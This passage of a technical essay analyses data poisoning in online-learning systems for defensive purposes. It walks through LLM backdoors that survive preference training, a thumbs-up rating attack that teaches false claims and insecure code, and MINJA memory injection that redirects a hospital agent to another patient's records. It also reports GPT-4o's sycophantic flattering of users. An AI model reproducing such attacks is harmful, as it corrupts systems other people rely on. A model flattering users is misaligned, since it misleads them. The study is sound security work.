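After learning to predict text, language models usually go through several more rounds of training, and each round may use data from different people. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then train it on people's preferences, either through a reward model or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

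In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in one round of training makes poison in another more effective. They used four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 examples in which the model refused a harmful request. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding a fixed phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90, was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and almost none that didn't.

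Clean preference training afterwards brought this backdoor's success rate close to zero, so an operator testing the finished model might conclude that it was gone. However, when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, restoring the backdoor took less poisoned preference data than planting it at that stage alone. On the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data needed to control 2% of the preference pairs to reach a 100% success rate. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, poisoning 1% of the pairs or less brought the success rate close to 100%.

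The effect was stronger with a reward model. Poisoning 5% of its preference pairs did very little without earlier poison, and poisoning 2% of the refusals did very little if the later training was clean. Doing both produced a working backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates such a backdoor without removing it.

In the same paper, splitting a fixed poisoning "budget" between fine-tuning and DPO works better than using it all on DPO. But the budget adds percentages of two datasets, and half a percent of the refusals is not the same number of examples as half a percent of the preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which attack needs fewer examples. For anyone running a live training stream, the more important result is that poison from an earlier update can lie dormant and reduce the amount a later attack needs. An operator who measures each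 week's poisoning rate separately will miss this.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

In the running-centre model, the maximum distance an attacker can move the centre depends only on his share of the data. If honest data doubles, he has to double his own to keep the same maximum. Experiments on language models have produced a different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

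The results are compatible, because the poison's effect depends on how much honest data contradicts it. Every honest point pulls the running centre back. But if a trigger phrase never occurs in honest data, the attacker supplies every example of what follows it, even with a tiny share of the total data.

Suppose a crude model gives whichever answer most often followed a phrase in training. If the phrase appears in one honest conversation out of every 1,000, the retailer's 200,000 weekly conversations contain it 200 times, and the attacker needs just over 200 poisoned conversations to change the answer. With two million conversations he needs just over 2,000, so the attack depends on his share of the data. If no honest customer uses the phrase, a handful of poisoned conversations may be enough at either size, and only their number matters. Real networks also generalise between similar phrases,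 so they do not follow this arithmetic exactly.

Souly and colleagues' experiments show that a low overall poisoning rate is no evidence of safety against backdoors. At 700 scripted conversations a week, one account could supply 250 in less than three days. But the experiments do not show that 250 bad conversations can make the retailer's assistant do anything the attacker wants. The main experiments trained new models from scratch, whereas the retailer updates an existing model with many established behaviours. The attacker in the experiments wrote whole documents, but a customer may control only a rating or part of a conversation. Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is also much simpler than giving ordinary customers convincing but wrong refund advice, which thousands of honest conversations would contradict. The retailer also discards some records before training.

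### Ways of limiting each update

Operators can change the training procedure to limit the influence of injected data. Every such limit also applies to honest data, so it slows the model's response to real changes.

The simplest way to limit an attacker is to reduce the detector's step size. If it falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, the detector must process about 5,120 points from all sources, instead of 2,560, before an attacker who supplies 10% of them reaches nine tenths of his ceiling. This gives the operator more time to notice the attack but does not lower the ceiling, and the detector takes twice as long to follow a legitimate change.

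For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that example would make to the weights. Clipping limits each example's influence by shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If an update averages B examples with a learning rate (step size) of η, and an attacker supplied m of them, those m examples can directly move the weights by at most ηmC/B in that update. This bound holds only if the operator clips each example's gradient separately. Many training programs instead clip the average of the whole batch, so a single enormous gradient can still determine the direction of the update. Differential privacy adds random noise to clipped gradients, which limits how much each person's data can affect the distribution of results.

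Limiting how far one update can move the weights does not limit its eventual effect on the model's behaviour. The next clean batch starts from slightly different weights and produces different gradients, and in a neural network these differences can grow. A small change in the weights can also greatly change a few answers.

For the running centre, clipping means that the detector still learns from distant points, but treats them as if they were only r away. If the attacker has less than half the data, honest points can therefore pull the centre back even after it has moved more than r away from them. A detector that rejects distant points would ignore those honest points and could not recover. However, clipping slows the detector's response to sudden changes in honest behaviour. If the true centre jumps by 10r and the step is 0.001, a detector with no limits gets within r of the new centre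 after about 2,300 honest points. With clipping it needs about 9,000, and if it rejects distant points it never gets there.

A trimmed loss leaves out the examples that the current model fits worst, such as the worst 10% of each batch. This removes crude poison such as random labels, but does little against an attacker whose examples fit just well enough to be kept. Researchers have designed poisoning attacks to get past filters for unusual data. Trimming can also remove data the model needs. When the retailer launches a new product, conversations about it may be among the worst-fitting 10%, and the assistant then learns nothing about the product until somebody changes the rule. Operators can instead reject examples after measuring their effect on the model, which is a form of data validation.

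Mixing trusted data into each batch reduces the attacker's share. If he controls 20% of the live stream and half of every batch comes from trusted sources, he controls 10% of the batch, and the furthest he can move the centre in the running-centre model falls from 0.25r to 0.11r. The operator should not take the mixed-in examples from the trusted reference set, because testing a model on data it has trained on hides mistakes. Old trusted data also keeps the model from fully following changes in honest behaviour. If honest behaviour moves by a distance d, within the accepted region, while the trusted half stays where it was, the centre settles d/2 from its old position and stays there until the operator collects new trusted examples.

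Language-model training often penalises a model for moving too far from an earlier checkpoint. This related limit helps only if that checkpoint is clean. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage penalised distance from the fine-tuned model, which already contained the backdoor.

### Voting and what certificates assume

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a result. The easiest kind to understand uses voting. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that most of the models give. Each poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 38 of 50 models vote to approve a refund request and 12 vote to refuse it. If 12 approvals became refusals, approval would still win 26 to 24, so no set of 12 poisoned examples can reverse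 the decision.

Protection against 12 injected examples does little to stop someone who can script hundreds of conversations. If the retailer assigns whole accounts to parts, the same proof covers 12 accounts, however many conversations each one sends. The retailer still has to make accounts hard enough to create that an attacker can't easily exceed that limit. Voting is also expensive because the retailer has to run 50 models. Each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so if 1,000 conversations mention a new product, each sees about 20 of them. Voting works best for decisions with a few possible answers, since 50 models writing free text will rarely produce the same sentence.

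*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by how long before training it starts and how long it lasts, instead of by the number of examples. Its defence takes a vote among models trained on data from different periods. Suppose an operator trains nine models, each on a separate week of data. An attack lasting seven days can touch at most two of those weeks, so it cannot reverse a vote of seven to two, even if the attacker wrote all of the data on those days. The guarantee requires timestamps that the attacker cannot forge, and it weakens as the attack gets longer. A nine-week "Boiling Frog" attack reaches every model. The vote also responds slowly to real change, because a new pattern has to appear in most of the weeks before it can win.

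Many certificates assume that the attacker chooses the poisoned data in advance, but a user of a live product can watch the model change and adapt. *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* (Bose et al., 2025) computes bounds on the damage such attackers can do and uses them to design more robust learning algorithms. The paper illustrates its method on estimating an average and classifying data into two groups, so an operator who updates a language model cannot simply apply its numbers. Its assumption about the attacker still suits live learning much better than the assumption that the poisoned data is fixed.

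One recent certificate does apply to language models, because it drastically restricts what training can learn from the data. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose a method called BBoxER that uses no gradients. It proposes small random modifications to an existing model and compares the candidates, for example by asking users which of two versions they prefer. Only the winner of each comparison affects the next step. If s users vote in each of b comparisons and an attacker can change m votes in each, the stated bound on the probability that he changes the final model is

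b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The formula assumes that users vote independently. For ten comparisons of 200,000 votes each, with ten poisoned votes in each, it gives a bound of about 19%. With 56 poisoned votes in each comparison, or 0.028% of its votes, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If the attacker sees the honest votes before choosing which way to push, the chance of success in an evenly split comparison is about twice what the formula gives for a single comparison, so an operator should treat these figures as rough.

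The bound is most pessimistic when candidates are almost equally good, since a few votes can then decide between them. An attacker with ten votes cannot reverse a comparison that one candidate wins by thousands of votes. BBoxER cannot remove poison from the model it starts with, and it learns slowly because each comparison between two candidates provides only one bit of information. Labiad and colleagues ran it for a few hundred model evaluations and report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning tests. But with 200 comparisons of 200,000 votes each, the bound already exceeds 100% when the attacker controls three votes per comparison.

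## Poisoning through ratings, clicks and stored conversations

An attacker who can write training answers can poison a model fairly easily. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another, then trained 22 language models on them. In one attack, they rewrote preferred answers to mention a company or a political topic and added a fixed phrase to the user's question. The phrase made such mentions more frequent by 82 percentage points on average in the most affected model and by under one point in the least affected. Larger models were not reliably safer.

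The retailer's customers can only choose what to ask the assistant and how to rate its replies, but an attacker can use both to get an answer of his choice into the training data with a good rating.

### Rewarding the answer the attacker wants

The attacker first needs the model to give the answer he wants some of the time, which he can arrange by telling it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. He then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false statement and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. The training stream then contains answers the model actually gave and ratings submitted by a real account.

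*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack and sets three conditions for a useful prompt. The prompt should resemble the question ordinary users will later ask, so that the training carries over. It should produce the attacker's desired answer often enough for the attacker to reward it. It should not produce that answer every time, because the model would then have nothing left to learn.

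The third condition follows from the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Most of the experiments used a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. For one rated answer, the loss is

L = 1 − σ( fβ[r − z] ), where r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. π is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the checkpoint that training started from. The term z measures how far the model has drifted from that checkpoint overall, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

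The prompts used in the attack differ from other prompts in how much the probability of the answer can still change. Hillel and colleagues instead attribute the attack's strength to its use of prompts for which r is close to zero, but r is zero for every prompt at the start of training, because π and π_ref are the same.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the model gives the one the attacker wants with probability p. The model computes p from an internal score, and one thumbs-up for the wanted answer raises that score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model already gives that answer every time, the thumbs-up has no effect. If the model almost never gives it, a thumbs-up would have a large effect, but the attacker rarely sees the answer and so can rarely rate it. The average effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p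 is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Also giving the other answer a thumbs-down when it appears doubles the average effect at every value of p, so the best target is still a model that gives each answer half the time.

The same conclusion holds for DPO, but for a different reason. DPO learns from pairs of answers, so the attacker needs an example of each answer. If he asks twice, the chance of getting one of each is 2p(1 − p), which is also highest when p is 50%.

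Models follow the instruction to choose at random well enough for this to work. GPT-5 gave the intended answer in 43% of samples. Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, two open models with 7 billion parameters each, gave it in 47% and 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

### Results of the rating attack

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They tried to teach the model that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa and that false financial headlines were true. They also tried to make it write code with a setting that turns off the check on a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper impersonate the site.

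| What the attacker wanted | Type of test | Poisoned examples | Share of answers the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the invented animal | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
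| Insecure code | Open answer | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animal or false news | Open answer | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | The model went back to its usual answers |
| False claims, at a higher dose | Open answer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The 65% comes from prompts that added the question "What is a wag?" to the instruction to choose at random. Without the question, the result was 51%. Chance is 50% with two answers, so 51% means that the model had stopped recognising the animal as invented but had not really come to prefer the false claim. When the researchers wrote the poisoned training examples themselves, the model chose the false claim 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. An attacker who can only rate answers is therefore much weaker than one who can write the training examples.

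The attack barely changed the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. An operator who checked only general benchmarks before releasing the update would probably have missed the attack.

The result with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for the backdoors that needed about 250 documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because clean feedback is mostly about other subjects and doesn't counteract the false claim. However, the model chose false headlines 34% of the time before the attack, so the attacker was strengthening an existing tendency.

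The evidence is much weaker in the open-answer tests, which are closer to normal use because customers' questions don't usually come with a false answer to choose. The invented animal and the false news did not carry over to these tests even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. With half of 10,000 examples poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect more poison to close this gap, but they have not shown that it does.

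Insecure code is the exception, and the researchers suggest this is because the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so training only had to change which one it tended to write. If that is right, an attacker would have more success encouraging something a model already does occasionally than teaching it a new fact. At the retailer, an attacker might get the assistant to offer replacements without asking for the faulty item back.

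The training method also matters. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, the effect was 11% in the choice between two answers and 5% in open answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 65%. Their experiments used small open models and interaction logs they assembled themselves. They did not test a commercial pipeline, where the operator may discard strange prompts, combine ratings with other rewards, or limit how many ratings it accepts from one account.

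The attack would take little effort to try on the retailer. If each conversation has a 50% chance of producing the wanted answer, an attacker needs about 200 conversations to collect 100 that he can reward. One account sending 100 scripted conversations a day could do this in two days. Those 100 rewarded conversations would be 0.05% of the week's data. The most diluted test in *LLM Hypnosis* used about 1% poisoned data, so nobody knows whether the attack would still work at this level. The attacker also has to put the wanted answer in his own prompts, which gives the retailer something to search for.

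### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings have already helped to change a commercial model in a way its operator did not want, even without an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

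OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback and its failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

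A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. It called its explanation an early assessment and said the changes "may have played a part". Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed only the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

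OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the same approval that the model had just been trained to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add tests for sycophancy, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a release.

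The episode shows that ratings can contribute to a change across a whole service, and that a large company can release the result. It doesn't show that a few hostile accounts could do the same, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and the bias came from a preference that many honest people share. But the change was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations. A change to the advice about one product would reach far fewer people, so it would probably last longer than the four days between the start of OpenAI's release and the start of its rollback.

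### Fake views and clicks

Online shops and video sites also learn from what people do besides rating items. Many recommend items that other visitors viewed together, assuming that people will view them together again. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) studied how to exploit this. They call one person's visit to two items a co-visitation.

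Yang and colleagues describe a graph in which each point represents an item and stores its number of views. Links between the points record co-visitations. When an attacker opens a popular product and then his own, the site strengthens the link between them. If he does this often enough, his product appears among the recommendations on the popular product's page. He can also push a competitor out of those recommendations by strengthening links to other products until they outrank it. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can make only a limited number of fake visits, so he must choose which items to visit.

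Suppose a shop shows five recommendations on each product page, and the fifth has 40 co-visitations with the page's product. To replace it with a new item that has none, an attacker must fake 41. On a busier page where the fifth has 5,000, the attacker must fake 5,001, so targeting many quiet pages may work better.

Suppose the shop now divides each item's co-visitations by its total views, to stop bestsellers from appearing everywhere. If the fifth recommendation has 1,000 views, its score is 40/1,000, or 4%. An attacker whose item has 100 real views needs only five fake visits to beat it, because 5/105 is about 4.8%. The rule helps legitimate new products compete, but it also means the attacker needs only about an eighth as many fake visits as before.

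Other recommenders are also vulnerable to a small number of accounts. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that when 1% of users were fake, the system could recommend the attacker's item to 580 times more people in certain scenarios. Such a large multiple is easiest to reach when the system recommended the item to hardly anyone before.

Newer research focuses on signals such as views and purchases because real services have far more of them than ratings. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) records these signals in a table where 1 means that a user interacted with an item and 0 means that the user's opinion of it is unknown. In this format, an attacker can create a convincing fake customer just by choosing which items it visits, without writing anything.

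Search engines can learn from clicks too. Their main difficulty, even with honest users, is that people click on results near the top simply because they see them first. A standard method, described by Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, varies the order of the results at random. When a user clicks on one result and passes over another, the method multiplies that preference by

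ρ = P(R*) / [P(R) + P(R*)]

where P(R) is the probability of the order that the user saw and P(R*) is the probability of the same order with the two results swapped.

Suppose a search returns two results, and the ranking model puts a rival above the attacker's page 90% of the time. A click on the attacker's page counts for 0.1 when the results appear in their usual order and 0.9 when they are reversed. If he clicks on it every time, his clicks count for 0.18 on average. If the model is equally likely to put either page first, every click counts for 0.5. So, as with ratings, fake clicks have the most influence where the model's ranking is least certain. The formula corrects for the position of a result, but it cannot distinguish an interested reader's click from a paid one.

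In the same paper's simulation of a network of 100 users' computers, 20 malicious ones reduced a measure of ranking quality from 0.42 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect. They did this by sending altered models directly to the other computers, since the system has no central server, so the result does not show how much damage fake clicks would do. The proposed defence, RankGuard, accepts another computer's model only to the extent that it explains the user's own past clicks better than the current model does. A shop that pools everyone's clicks cannot copy this directly, because its history already includes the attacker's clicks.

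An attacker may not need fake clicks if he can get the victim to provide real ones. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) simulated an AI agent that manages a person's social media account and likes posts on their behalf. The site scored each post by multiplying its similarity to the user's profile by one plus its average similarity to the last five liked posts. The attacker planted a series of posts that started very close to the user's interests and gradually moved away from them. Each like raised the scores of the next posts in the series.

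Suppose an honest post has a profile similarity of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.60 to the recent likes, so it scores 0.80 × 1.60, or 1.28. A planted post with a profile similarity of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.90 to the recent likes scores 1.33 and appears above it. Similarity to the recent likes can at most double a score, which limits how poorly a planted post can match the profile. By the formula in *The Like Trap*, if the honest posts competing for the last place in the selection have a profile similarity of 0.80, a planted post needs at least about 0.59 to be selected. The experiments involved one agent at a time and ignored the popularity and age of posts, both of which real sites may use.

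### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory of past jobs. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples. If customers share one memory, a record from one customer can change what the agent does for another, even though the model's weights stay the same.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how to exploit this using only ordinary requests, in an attack they call MINJA. Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this redirection in its reasoning, and the system saves the question and the reasoning together.

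The attacker then asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves the earlier record, follows its example and supplies the missing part of the redirection itself. After several rounds the attacker can leave the claim out. The memory now contains a harmless question about patient A, followed by the false redirection in the agent's own words. As in the rating attack, the attacker never writes the harmful answer into storage. Because the agent searches for similar questions, it is likely to find this record when a doctor asks about A.

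Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to create a bad record succeeded, and the agents then followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of test questions about the victim. The second figure was 57% for swapping patients in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, but 99% for redirecting shoppers from one product to another on the GPT-4o shopping agent. The shopping agent saved only jobs that satisfied the user, which did not stop the attack because the attacker was the user. In the medical and shopping tests, the agents' performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2% on average.

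The setting favoured the attacker, however. For each target, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack questions with 50 honest ones (10 with 30 for the general agent). None of the honest questions mentioned the victim, so the agent had almost no correct examples to retrieve when somebody asked about that patient or product. Even these unrelated questions sometimes weakened the attack. As their number rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on another medical database and in the shop.

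In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested what happens when the memory does contain correct examples. They experimented on a medical agent using two smaller models. Before the attack, they added six legitimate records, two of them about the victim.

| Model | Success with an empty memory | Success with six legitimate records | Success with six records when the agent retrieves ten examples instead of three |
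|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% | 27.27% |

The last column also used four attack questions instead of two, but doubling the number had made little difference by itself. Retrieving more examples helped the attack because the model now also received the bad records, where previously the system had retrieved only honest records that were more similar.

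Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one pair of patients and one question, with far fewer attack questions than Dong and colleagues had used. They also selected records by comparing the spelling of questions, whereas the original experiments compared their meaning. The total size of a memory matters less than how many correct records it contains about the attacker's target, and a new patient or a newly launched product may have none. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker can act immediately before the victim does.

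Both groups also tried to keep bad records out of the memory, with mixed results. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect suspicious requests. An instruction written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 attack requests on MIMIC-III but none of those in the shop. A general instruction caught 123 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate requests there.

Sunil and colleagues had a model give each new record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records that reached this stage, so the agent stored none of them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. A later filter based on the same score would have let all 54 through. The model judged records by their plausibility, and the attacker had written his requests to sound plausible.

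Giving each customer a separate memory blocks this direct route from one customer to another, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It doesn't stop an agent from saving false information it reads elsewhere. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page names a fake emergency travel service. An assistant reads the page, stores the claim and recommends the service a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. Forcepoint proposes recording the source of each memory and asking the user to confirm any new memory that contradicts an older one.

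An operator comparing such attacks should check what access each one assumes. *MemForm* (2026), a test of how agents form memories, separates attackers who influence what an agent experiences from those who can write directly to its memory. The hidden web page and MINJA belong to the first group, and an intruder who edits the database to the second. Defences against either are less developed than those against prompt injection. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work deals with injection and that poisoning has received comparatively little attention.

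## Security filters that learn from the attacks they catch

A filter that blocks attacks has to learn from attacks. Spam filters train on spam, antivirus products on malicious files, and jailbreak detectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its own rules. An attacker therefore only has to get caught to add his data to a security filter's training set, whereas on the retailer's support service he has to pass for an honest customer before his conversations are used for training.

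Checking labels doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can poison a filter with correctly labeled mail. The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" relied on false labels, but an attacker can also send real spam that mentions invoices and deliveries. The label "spam" is correct, but it covers the whole message, and the filter has to work out which parts made it spam. If harmless words appear in enough spam, the filter starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them. This availability attack also helps ordinary spammers if users get tired of losing mail and turn the filter off.

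### How a harmless word gets a spam score

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message. Early tests suggested that such filters were hard to mislead. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks that he tried in 2004 on a filter called POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other attack worked but required sending 10,000 messages to a single user. A remote image in the messages showed the sender which ones had arrived, revealing a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Both attacks were meant to evade the filter without changing what it had learned.

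For the 2006 article, he tested poisoning on a filter that trained on every message it received, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it spam messages whose text was a single made-up word, which reduced the share of spam messages that contained any given real spam word. If a word appears in 300 of 1,000 spam messages, for example, 100,000 extra one-word messages cut its share from 30% to about 0.3%. But he needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

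Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. However, he tested only attacks meant to get spam delivered, and blocking legitimate mail turned out to be easier. He also reports a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

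In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured how little mail such an attack needs. They studied SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that all his messages would enter training with the correct label, spam. SpamBayes starts by giving each word w the score

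P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

Suppose that the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and that an attacker adds 101 spam messages, or 1% of the new total. All of them contain the three words in this table:

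| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A rarer word | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| A word new to the filter | 0 | 0 | None | 1.00 |

The common word still doesn't look like spam, because it appears in 500 legitimate messages and only 151 spam messages. The rarer word had the same score before the attack but now looks like strong evidence of spam. The names of customers, suppliers and projects are often rare in this way, although the messages that contain them may matter most to the recipient. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, but this has little effect on a word that has appeared in 101 messages.

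An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each message. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. His share of the text was much larger than his share of the messages, because each message was so long. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who limits the number of messages per sender should therefore also limit how much text each message contributes.

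To block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, the attacker can send much shorter mail containing words he expects that message to include. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 300 attack messages, an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 target messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, the attack changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets.

One defense measured each message's effect on the filter before training on it, and caught all the dictionary messages but not the targeted ones. The researchers also tried adjusting the scores at which SpamBayes calls a message spam. This kept legitimate mail from being marked as spam, but almost all real spam moved into the "unsure" category, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

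Spammers keep changing their messages, so operators can't avoid the problem by no longer training filters on attacks. Graham-Cumming cites experiments by Lowd and Meek in which retraining a filter stopped several evasion methods, even when the new training data was poisoned.

### Misleading signature generators and antivirus products

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Polygraph, a research system, collected samples of a worm's network traffic and generated a signature, a pattern for blocking later copies. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a worm's author could mislead Polygraph even if every sample was labeled correctly.

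One of Polygraph's methods builds a signature from the features that all its worm samples share and blocks only traffic that contains every one of them. Suppose a worm's author adds 400 unnecessary features to each copy. Polygraph includes them all in the signature, so when the author leaves one out, new copies no longer match. Once Polygraph catches one of these copies, it removes the missing feature from the signature, and the author then leaves out another.

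Newsome and colleagues calculated how much time this gives the worm. Their model has a million vulnerable computers, and Polygraph watches 1,000 addresses. If the worm picks addresses at random, it reaches about 1,000 vulnerable computers for every watched address it hits. They assumed that Polygraph normally needs five samples for an accurate signature, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 computers (about 0.5%). With the 400 extra features, Polygraph needs 400 samples, and the worm infects 330,000 computers (33%). The model favors the defender, because it assumes that every new signature reaches all computers instantly.

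Polygraph's Bayesian method resists this attack, but an attacker can make it score some legitimate requests higher than the worm. The method divides how often each feature appears in worm traffic by how often it appears in legitimate traffic, then multiplies the ratios for the features in a request. Suppose that 5% of legitimate requests contain ten harmless features, which always appear together, and that each copy of the worm contains three of the ten, chosen at random. Each feature then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of legitimate requests, a ratio of six. A legitimate request with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the features it needs to work. If that ratio is 10,000, the worm scores about 2.2 million.

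Any threshold low enough to catch the worm therefore also blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and more samples of the same kind do not help. The method fails because it counts ten features that always appear together as ten independent pieces of evidence. Newsome and colleagues suggest analysing what each feature does in an attack, since a worm needs some of its bytes to break into a computer and carries others only to confuse the learner.

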